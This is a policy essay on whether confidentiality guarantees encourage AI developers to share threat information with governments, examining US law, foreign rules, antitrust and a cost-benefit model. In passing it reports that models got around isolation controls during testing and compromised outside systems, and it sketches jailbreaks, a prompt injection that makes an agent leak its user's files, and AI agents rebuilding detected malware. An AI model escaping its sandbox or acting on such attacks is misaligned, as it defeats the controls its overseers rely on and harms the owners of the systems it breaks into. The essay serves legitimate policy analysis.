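# Confidentiality Guarantees for Sharing AI Threat Information with Government, and Whether They Encourage Disclosure

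## What is shared, and what a company risks by sharing it

Companies that build advanced AI models often learn of security threats before governments do. Attackers use the companies' products, so account logs contain evidence of their activity. The companies' models find flaws in other people's software, and their testers see what a new model can do before outsiders have access to it. Governments want this information to defend networks, prosecute crimes and plan for attacks, but they get most of it only if a company chooses to share it.

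A confidentiality guarantee is a promise, in law or contract, that shared information will not be made public or passed on beyond stated limits. Industry bodies and policy researchers often recommend such guarantees, usually alongside some protection from lawsuits or penalties, because they expect companies to tell governments more as a result. This is plausible, but the claim also serves the companies' interests, which is a good reason to test it.

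Existing commitments to share information are loose. In 2023, AI developers promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) measures companies against this text. The safety framework of the AI developer xAI is no firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it as saying that the company "may notify and cooperate with" law enforcement about an imminent threat if it decides that this is warranted.

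The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law after a defined event. Confidentiality guarantees matter most for information sharing, because companies can legally choose not to do it.

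### Five kinds of information

AI models now find large numbers of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the US developer Anthropic, describes one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials that browsers use to recognize real websites, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine to visitors. The flaw has since been patched.

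A threat indicator is a technical detail that helps others recognize an attack, such as a malicious address or file signature. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists malware from a group Anthropic labels GTG-20006, whose methods and targets the company considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used AI for much of its phishing and malware development, and its AI agents automatically rebuilt any tool that a security product had begun to detect.

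Companies also learn about jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to do what its developer meant to block. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the most consequential case so far, in which the US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 over a jailbreak that the company called narrow and nonuniversal.

A misuse report describes a customer using, or trying to use, a model to cause harm. For example, Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed.

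The remaining kind is a test result that reveals a dangerous capability. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multistep attacks.

These kinds of information lose their usefulness or sensitivity at different rates. Publicizing a flaw does little harm once everyone has patched it. A malicious address is useful for perhaps days, until the attacker switches to another. A dangerous capability can't be patched, and once one developer's model has it, other models are likely to follow, so the useful information is how soon they will.

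### Three routes

A company can report a threat directly to a government. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods.

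Companies can also share threat information with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have exchanged material ranging from security vulnerabilities to collections of jailbreaks. Governments are not yet part of this exchange.

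The older route is through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a third party through which companies in one sector exchange threat information. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the idea dates from a presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set one up. The council now has 28 member organizations. Most ISACs are private nonprofits funded by member fees, federal grants or both. According to MITRE (2017), a nonprofit research organization, members often submit information anonymously, and the center typically analyzes it and distributes the findings.

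AI has no settled channel for sharing threat information. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the National Cyber Director's office to establish an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that the center was still unfinished in February 2026. Other channels have since been launched or planned. In July, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) covered the launch of Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. In August, an Nvidia-backed alliance was planning an exchange for findings, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).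 Hersman saw no established channel between government and industry for biological threats.

### What a company risks

A misuse report is also a dated record of what the company knew, which makes it useful in a lawsuit. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards blocked many of the Yemen cell's requests, but not all. Someone injured by such a rocket could present that admission to a jury.

Regulators may act on the same document, and the June shutdown is a warning of what that could mean for a company. The government ordered Mythos and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, offline on June 12, and Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman, who wants closer cooperation between the two sides, described the government's handling of its controls as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and said trust was running low. A developer deciding whether to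 report its own jailbreak will consider that shutdown, regardless of who first told the government about the June jailbreak.

Once a document is in an agency's files, anyone may request it under freedom of information law, including journalists, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. Release could also expose trade secrets. A useful account of a jailbreak explains how the company's filters work and where they fail, and a test result shows rivals how strong an unreleased model is.

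Sharing with rivals also carries an antitrust risk, because competitors who exchange technical information can appear to be colluding. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that exemption as a model for AI safety. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that existing protections may not cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

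Bad publicity is harder to prevent by law, and partial disclosure evidently also does harm. The government alluded to the cryptographic findings on December 2, three days before the companies spoke. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Last, a leak can help attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends treating any sharing system as a high-value asset, because a compromised system could increase risk instead of reducing it. The public largely shares the company's interest in preventing such a leak, but may not share its interest in avoiding most of the other risks, since the public might well want the lawsuit, the investigation or the news coverage.

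### Who gains from a report

A report mostly benefits people other than the reporter. When Anthropic reports a flaw in a widely used library, every organization that relies on the library becomes safer, while Anthropic bears the cost of checking the flaw. According to Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026), by November 2, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws its models had flagged and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic hires six such firms to reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write it up.

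Misuse reports also help others more than the company that shares them. Banning an account removes much of the company's problem, at least for a while, but the ministries and drone makers that GTG-20006 targeted still have to find the malware. Anthropic also described a reseller platform that served virologists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The competitor needed to know this more than Anthropic did, and Anthropic shared its findings with the affected labs and government authorities.

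Economists call such a benefit to others a positive externality. A company that weighs only its own gains against its own risks will report less than would be best for everyone. Reciprocity and reputation close some of the gap, since a firm that shares may receive useful information in return and may improve its standing. A confidentiality guarantee lowers the company's risk from filing a report but doesn't increase its gain.

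### Four different promises

People who promise "confidentiality" may mean any of four things, and each protects against something different.

Secrecy limits who may see the information, often only for a set period. The software industry, for example, conventionally publishes a vulnerability 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

Anonymity hides who supplied the information but leaves the recipient free to use the content. Under the Chatham House Rule, for example, people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, published by the Luxembourg response team CIRCL, explains that CIRCL applies the rule to written reports with a separate tag, for instance when the finder of a vulnerability does not want to be named. Anonymity depends on de-identification, which means removing details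 that would show who made a report or whom it concerns. This is difficult with only half a dozen leading developers, because anyone in the field could guess which company wrote a report on an unreleased model's hacking capabilities.

A use limit restricts what the recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations and preparing for incidents, all of which must serve safety or security. A firm that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may use it to strengthen its own model's defenses, but not to gain a commercial advantage. An equivalent limit for government would bar agencies from regulating or suing a company based on information the company volunteered.

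Immunity removes the penalty itself. It commonly takes the form of a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company if it meets stated conditions, such as reporting promptly. If a whistleblower gives the agency the same facts, immunity for the underlying conduct still protects the company, whereas a use limit on the company's report may not.

Confusing these risks leads to promises that don't address what a company fears. An agency can keep a report secret and still order the model offline, and immunity from fines does not prevent bad publicity. *AI Security Priorities* treats the protections separately. It calls for handling rules, access tiers and use restrictions, with liability protection for good-faith reporting as a further legal safeguard.

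### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security professionals already have a common shorthand for secrecy, the Traffic Light Protocol. A British government body created it in 1999, and FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams, took over its standardization in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The sender labels the information to show how far recipients may pass it on. The current version, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels, one of them with a stricter variant.

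| Label | Who else may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

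Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get the sender's explicit permission, and the sender may add restrictions. But the protocol is a convention and carries no penalty for a breach. FIRST states that the labels are not meant to affect freedom of information law, so an agency cannot rely on a red label alone to refuse a records request. The labels also do not hide the sender's name or stop a regulator from acting on what it reads.

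### What would count as encouraging disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive harm or legal liability. It provides no measurements to support this, and its members are the firms that confidentiality guarantees would protect. Testing the claim would require comparing what companies tell a government under a promise of confidentiality with what the same companies would have told it without one.

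A promise of confidentiality might lead companies to report information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. It might also lead to better reports, which arrive earlier or name the safeguard that failed instead of describing the problem in general terms. Or companies might only give an agency in confidence what they would have published anyway, in which case the government gains little and the public may lose access to it.

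Raw counts of disclosures do not show whether a confidentiality guarantee encouraged them. As of November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, mainly because its models had become so good at finding them. It has confirmed many more that it lacks the capacity to report, and a stronger promise of secrecy would not speed up those reports. Anthropic also published the Russian and Yemeni cases itself, so a guarantee could have done little to encourage their disclosure.

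A confidentiality guarantee could have more effect on the sharing of information that companies withhold from the public. Anthropic's accounts of biological misuse omit the institutions, countries and specific agents involved, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how it found the cryptographic weaknesses. A guarantee would add something new if it brought such details to officials who would not otherwise have received them.

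## What the law protects and where protection stops

A confidentiality guarantee can bring in new information only if it adds to the protection existing law provides. In the United States, that protection comes mainly from the 2015 Act, which Congress wrote with malware and network intrusions in mind. The Act strongly protects a fairly narrow class of technical information, and it keeps expiring. The House of Representatives voted on December 9, 2026 to extend it by about three months, two days before it was due to expire.

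### Sharing under the 2015 Act

Any company may share threat indicators with any other company or with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. It may also share defensive measures, which are techniques for detecting or blocking an attack, such as a filter rule. Sharing is voluntary, and under the codified text in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a company that shares gains no right to similar information in return.

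The Act bars lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act provides, and a court must promptly dismiss any such suit. Suppose attackers use a chatbot to break into a hospital, and the developer gives the government the attackers' addresses and tools. A customer cannot sue the developer for sharing those details, but a patient whose records the attackers stole can still sue over the developer's failure to stop them, because the Act gives no immunity for what the company did or failed to do before it shared.

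When a company shares information with the federal government, this immunity also depends on the channel it uses. The Department of Homeland Security runs the official channel, which takes indicators by email, web form or automated feed. Companies may go outside it to discuss an indicator they have already shared, or to talk to their own regulator about a threat. The president may open a second channel at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or its National Security Agency. An AI developer that instead shares information with the Commerce Department's AI standards center, which tests models with developers, probably doesn't get immunity, although the Act's other protections still apply.

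Homeland Security must automatically pass the indicators a company shares with it to other agencies. The list in govinfo includes Commerce, Defense, Energy, the Treasury, the Director of National Intelligence and Justice, which employs the federal prosecutors.

Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, by reviewing the material or using software that strips it out. An attacker's email address can stay. Chat logs are harder to clean because someone who uses a model to write phishing emails may paste in the names, employers and messages of the intended victims, and the developer has to decide which of these an investigator needs.

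Companies that receive an indicator must respect any lawful restriction the sender has placed on it. A Traffic Light Protocol label could count as such a restriction, which would give the label some legal force that the protocol lacks on its own.

### What the government may do with an indicator

The Act requires an agency to withhold any indicator it receives under the Act from freedom of information requests "without discretion", so officials cannot release one even if they think the public should see it. State open records laws don't apply to indicators either. Sharing an indicator does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. The government must also treat an indicator as the company's proprietary information, but only if the company designates it that way, so a hurried report that omits the designation gets less protection.

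Federal agencies may use indicators only for purposes listed in the law. They may use them to protect systems, trace the source of a threat, respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and protect children. They may also use them to prosecute certain crimes, including espionage, theft of trade secrets and computer fraud.

Computer fraud is an awkward item on that list for AI developers. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), OpenAI said that its models got around isolation controls during internal security tests in July 2026 and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer that reports such a break-in under the Act is describing an intrusion by its own product in a report that prosecutors may read. Computer fraud generally requires intent, so a careless developer is probably in little danger,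 but the use limit does not remove that danger.

The Act gives companies firmer protection against regulators. Federal, state and local governments may not use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. Agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may still use indicators to inform new rules. A company's report could therefore contribute to a rule that later binds it, but a regulator could not fine the company based on the report.

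A developer that remembers the June shutdown of Anthropic's models would want a ban like this on using shared information to regulate it, but could not be sure that the ban would help. The ban protects only lawful activities, so an agency that thinks the company broke the law could argue that the ban does not apply. It is also unclear whether an emergency order to take a model offline counts as regulating. Like other use limits, the ban does not cover the same facts if the agency gets them from someone else.

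### Which AI information the Act covers

These protections depend on whether the information counts as a threat indicator. The Act defines that term more broadly than everyday usage does, to include software vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident causes, as well as addresses and file signatures. But almost every item on the list must relate to a "cybersecurity threat" or a "security vulnerability". Both terms, now defined in section 650 of Title 6, concern harm to computer systems and the data in them.

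| Information | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | Yes | The definition names vulnerabilities |
| Malicious address or malware signature | Yes | This is what Congress had in mind |
| Jailbreak | Doubtful | It depends on whether the defeated safeguard protects a computer system |
| Misuse report | In part | Reports of cyberattacks qualify, while reports of weapons work generally do not |
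| Dangerous capability | Mostly not | A test result describes what a model could do, not an attack |

The wolfSSL flaw that Anthropic's model found clearly qualifies as a vulnerability. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 probably do too. A vulnerability can be an attribute of a "process, or procedure" as well as of software, and breaking encryption is a way to defeat a security control.

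Jailbreaks are the hardest to classify under the statute, which defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. Some attacks on models plainly threaten these, such as a prompt injection that hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will leak its user's files. But a filter that stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen protects people outside the computer, and a jailbreak that gets past the filter leaves the system running as before. The statute's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer term of service, and a court might see many jailbreaks that way. There is a stronger case for protecting information about a jailbreak that produces working attack code, because it is a step toward an attack on somebody's system.

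*AI Integrity* raised doubts about data poisoning, which is a similar case. An attacker who breaks into a developer's servers and alters the training data has harmed the integrity of stored information, but one who publishes misleading pages and waits for the developer to collect them may not have done anything unauthorized.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said there was a good argument that the law's present wording covers "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would like Congress to define things like distillation attacks. In such an attack, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, often collecting them through large numbers of accounts. Paying customers ordinarily receive the same outputs, so it is difficult to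 say what the rival has broken into.

How much of a misuse report the Act protects depends on the customer's aim. Anthropic's account of the Russian group that built malware with Claude consists largely of protected material, but its account of the Yemeni rocket cell does not, because the cell was not attacking a computer. The Act mentions terrorism and weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which agencies may use an indicator, so those mentions do not make a report about a biological weapon an indicator.

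The Act protects capability results least. If a model finds a flaw during testing, the company can share the flaw under the Act. But a finding that a new model can carry out a multistep intrusion on its own describes no particular attack or vulnerability. A company could argue that the finding is covered because it describes an attribute of a future threat, but a cautious company lawyer would hesitate to rely on that. For biological capabilities, there is hardly any argument for coverage. The Act is therefore weakest for the information that governments have the fewest other ways to get, since outsiders can often find a software flaw themselves but cannot test an unreleased model.

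### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which expired at the end of September 2025 as a government shutdown began. The law that ended the shutdown in November revived the Act until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again before Congress renewed it through the end of September. According to EconoTimes, another stopgap, which became law on September 2, extended it to December 11. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026) wrote of "a handful" in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

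On December 8, House leaders released a spending bill that would extend the Act to March 19, 2027. The House passed it the next day by 344 to 74, according to *The House passes a short-term government funding bill* (Freking, 2026). The Senate was working on its own larger package and had postponed its first procedural vote, according to *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown* (Heckman, 2026). As of December 9, the Senate had not acted, and the Act was still due to expire on December 11.

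The sunset clause keeps the Act's provisions in force for anything companies shared while it was law, so an agency cannot make that information public just because the Act has expired. But a company that shares information during a lapse does so without the Act's immunity, disclosure exemption or use limit. One of the renewal bills before the Senate would have backdated the liability protection to cover the 2025 lapse, which suggests that its sponsor took the legal risk seriously.

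Few people in Washington oppose the Act itself. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported that 35 industry groups were pressing for renewal. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that business groups wanted a ten-year renewal attached to the annual defense bill. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. The obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law.

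Senator Paul wants an amendment that would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech" by sending the FBI to social media companies and threatening them. The amendment responds to Paul's accusation that CISA, the agency, pushed platforms during the Biden administration to moderate posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Paul told Roll Call that a long-term renewal would be acceptable with the amendment.

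Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, replies that Paul confuses the law with the agency that shares its initials. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035, one of them without changes, and says that Paul has not allowed any long-term extension to advance. In the House, the Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved its own extension to 2035, but the bill has not reached the floor.

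The Act's text supports Peters. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, and a post about vaccines is not a threat indicator. Paul's amendment addresses a different problem, and the Act's approaching expiration gives Paul leverage to demand it. The worry would be stronger if Congress widened the Act to cover every kind of AI misuse. AI companies also report political influence campaigns, and protected channels for those reports would bring government closer to judging speech.

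The dispute may ease soon. Democrats take over the Senate on January 3, and Matishak expects the committee to go to Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who cosponsored the bill to renew the law unchanged for ten years. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the present text, to give Congress time to update it for AI. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but suspects that the uncertainty has discouraged organizations that might have started sharing.

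### Two protections that do not expire

The oldest special protection for security information is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and CISA now runs. A company submits information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks or communications networks, and states in writing that it is submitting voluntarily and expects protection. Once CISA accepts the information, it is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. An official who knowingly leaks it can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year.

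Unlike the 2015 Act, the program also bars the government and private plaintiffs from using a submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, provided that the company submitted it in good faith. But the program protects only the copy in the government's files, so a plaintiff may still obtain the same facts from the company's own records through the courts.

The 2002 definition covers an AI company's information only if it concerns critical infrastructure. The definition includes potential attacks as well as actual ones, so a finding that a model can break into the kind of network that utilities use might well qualify, even though it fits the 2015 Act badly. A report that a model can help someone make a pathogen probably would not qualify, because the danger is to people, not infrastructure.

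Where no special statute applies, companies rely on the Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, when a company had been required to hand over information, most courts protected it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in from food stamps, and a grocery trade group went to court to keep the figures secret.

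The majority held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information could lose its protection if the government gave no assurance. Three justices would have kept the requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

So if an official tells a developer in writing that a jailbreak report will stay private, that assurance helps bring the report within the exemption. The agency can give it at no expense and without a new law. But the exemption only governs requests from the public. It does not stop the agency from passing the report to a regulator or using it in an investigation, and it does not cover a report that is not commercial information. A developer could argue that an account of how its filters failed is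 commercial, but the argument is weaker for a description of what a customer in Yemen was building.

### The White House memo of December 2026

On December 7, 2026, the White House told regulatory agencies to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, agencies have a year and should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring, including for incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

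On November 12, President Trump's AI task force considered how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. Members also discussed standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share security information, but the task force adopted no rules.

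The memo is meant to fill the gap in the 2015 Act by letting a company that comes forward possibly escape penalties for the incident itself, not only for telling the government about it. But the memo is policy, whereas the 2015 Act, the 2002 program and the Freedom of Information Act are statutory, so courts enforce them and agencies cannot set them aside. The White House can instruct agencies to use their discretion leniently, but it can also withdraw that instruction. It can likewise withdraw the June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

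An agency also cannot waive penalties that others can seek. If a bank regulator promises not to fine a bank that reports an AI-powered break-in, the bank's customers or a state attorney general may still sue. An agency could make its own promise harder to reverse by writing it into a formal regulation, which a successor would need a new rulemaking to undo. Until agencies propose protections, a company that relies on the memo when it reports is trusting the administration's goodwill. Hersman's account of the June shutdown suggests that developers trust that goodwill less than they used to.

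### Where companies have a duty to report

A confidentiality guarantee has less effect on disclosure where the law requires a company to report. The company cannot choose whether to tell the government, but it still has some choice over how frank to be, and confidentiality may affect that choice.

Once the final rules under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) take effect, companies in critical sectors will have to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress gave these compulsory reports more protection than the 2015 Act gives voluntary ones. They are exempt from disclosure laws, regulators generally may not use them against the company, and plaintiffs cannot obtain them or introduce them in court. In late September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was still promising that the final rules would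 fit with existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

Lawmakers elsewhere have combined duties and promises differently.

| Rule | Who reports what | Kept from the public? | Usable against the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's limited-use rule (2024) | Businesses, voluntarily, on cyber incidents | Largely | For crimes, but not for civil or regulatory enforcement |
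| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Developers of the most powerful models, by duty, on serious incidents | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, by duty, on critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, by duty, on critical safety incidents | At least trade secrets, under the state's general records law | Yes |

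Of the foreign rules, Australia's comes closest to the promise that US companies want. It covers what a business voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, or the National Cyber Security Coordinator. They may use the information to respond to the incident but not to pursue the business for civil or regulatory violations, and a regulator cannot use it as evidence against the business. The rule protects the whole account of an incident, including the victim's own mistakes, whereas the 2015 Act protects mainly technical details. The Australian government stresses that the rule is not a safe harbor. A privacy regulator can still investigate the same breach with its own powers, and the business gets no immunity if the regulator finds fault. Because the rule is about cyber incidents, it would do little to protect a report on a model's biological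 capabilities.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects only the confidentiality of companies' information. Officials who apply the Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. Nothing in the article stops the European Commission from using a company's incident report to investigate that company, and the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European lawmakers evidently expected the reporting duty and the fines to make companies report.

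California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries that large developers must submit on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. After considering the risk to trade secrets and security, the office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and it does not have to promise that nobody will act on them.

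New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The reporting duties cover less than their names suggest. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require a death or injury, or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The statute sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that significantly raises catastrophic risk. The Yemeni cell's failed rocket would not have triggered a report, and neither would the jailbreak behind the June shutdown, since nobody has described any injury from it. A developer that blocks an attempt to design a pathogen does not have to report it under SB 53 either.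 Reporting near misses, vulnerabilities and early warnings about capabilities remains voluntary, so a confidentiality guarantee still matters for them.

### Antitrust

Competitors that exchange information also risk antitrust lawsuits. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from the prices, costs and production plans that competitors might use to collude. The statement described how the two agencies would analyze such sharing, but it did not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

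The following year Congress put the reassurance into law. Under the 2015 Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition. It also lapses whenever the rest of the Act does, and companies must then rely on the 2014 statement.

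The exclusion of competitive plans may be most troublesome for AI developers. Telling a rival about a malicious address reveals nothing about a developer's business, but disclosing that an unreleased model can write working exploits reveals how good the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale. The developer could report the same finding to a government testing body without this problem, so the antitrust risk favors reporting dangerous capabilities to a government rather than to competitors.

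Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can hold safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said safety work does not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

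The suit is about a slowdown, not the exchange of threat information, and it does not threaten the sharing of malware signatures. But company lawyers will notice that public remarks about safety were enough to get four developers sued. Rivals who meet to compare dangerous capabilities could easily start discussing whether to delay a release, and the 2015 Act would not protect that discussion. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Regulators could quickly issue a statement on AI safety modeled on the one from 2014, but like that one, it would leave subscribers free to sue.

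### Secrecy and accountability

Critics have long objected that these protections let companies hide their failures by volunteering them to the government. When Congress created the critical infrastructure program in 2002, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont called its disclosure exemption the most severe weakening of the Freedom of Information Act in that law's history. An AI developer might similarly report a dangerous flaw in its safeguards, obtain a promise that regulators will not use the report, and keep selling the model while the people at risk remain unaware of the flaw.

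Defenders reply that the protection covers the submission, not the underlying facts. The 2015 Act does not limit companies' participation in federal investigations, voluntary or compelled. An agency that can demand documents can still demand the originals, a whistleblower can still speak, and an injured person can still sue and seek the company's records. Defenders add that without the promise of confidentiality, the government would not have received the report, so the public has lost nothing.

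That last step assumes that the company would otherwise have stayed silent, which is the claim that needs evidence. The rest of the reply is legally sound but has a practical weakness, because someone has to suspect that a document exists before demanding it. A reporter who has never heard of a jailbreak will not ask about it, and an official who has read about it in a protected report may have to show later that the investigation began from another source.

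The objection is stronger for serious harm than for routine technical detail. People who live near a laboratory accident have a good claim to know that an AI model contributed to it, but hardly anyone outside a security team needs a list of malicious addresses. A law could reflect that difference by requiring reports of severe incidents and protecting voluntary reports of lesser ones, and California's law partly does this. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents reported to it. Because there are so few developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company was involved.

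## Economic models of the decision to share

Suppose a company is deciding whether to tell a government about a threat. Let B be the company's own benefit from sharing, p the chance that someone leaks the information or uses it against the company, and C what that would cost the company. If it weighs only its own expected gains and losses, it shares when

B > p × C

Secrecy and use limits lower p, and immunity lowers C, but none of them raises B. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies that go to law enforcement hope to see the culprits punished and to recover some of their losses, and those that notify other companies hope for better security. An AI developer whose customer has misused a model often has no loss to recover, so its B may be small.

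### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer would gain $0.2 million from reporting a jailbreak, through useful advice and some goodwill, but would lose $10 million if the report reached plaintiffs or a hostile regulator. If the probability of that is 5 percent, the expected loss is $0.5 million and the developer stays silent. If a promise of confidentiality cuts the probability to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $0.1 million and the developer shares. Immunity could also lead the developer to share, even with the probability still at 5 percent, by cutting the $10 million loss to below $4 million. A developer with almost nothing to gain stays silent at either probability, because even an expected loss of $0.1 million exceeds its benefit.

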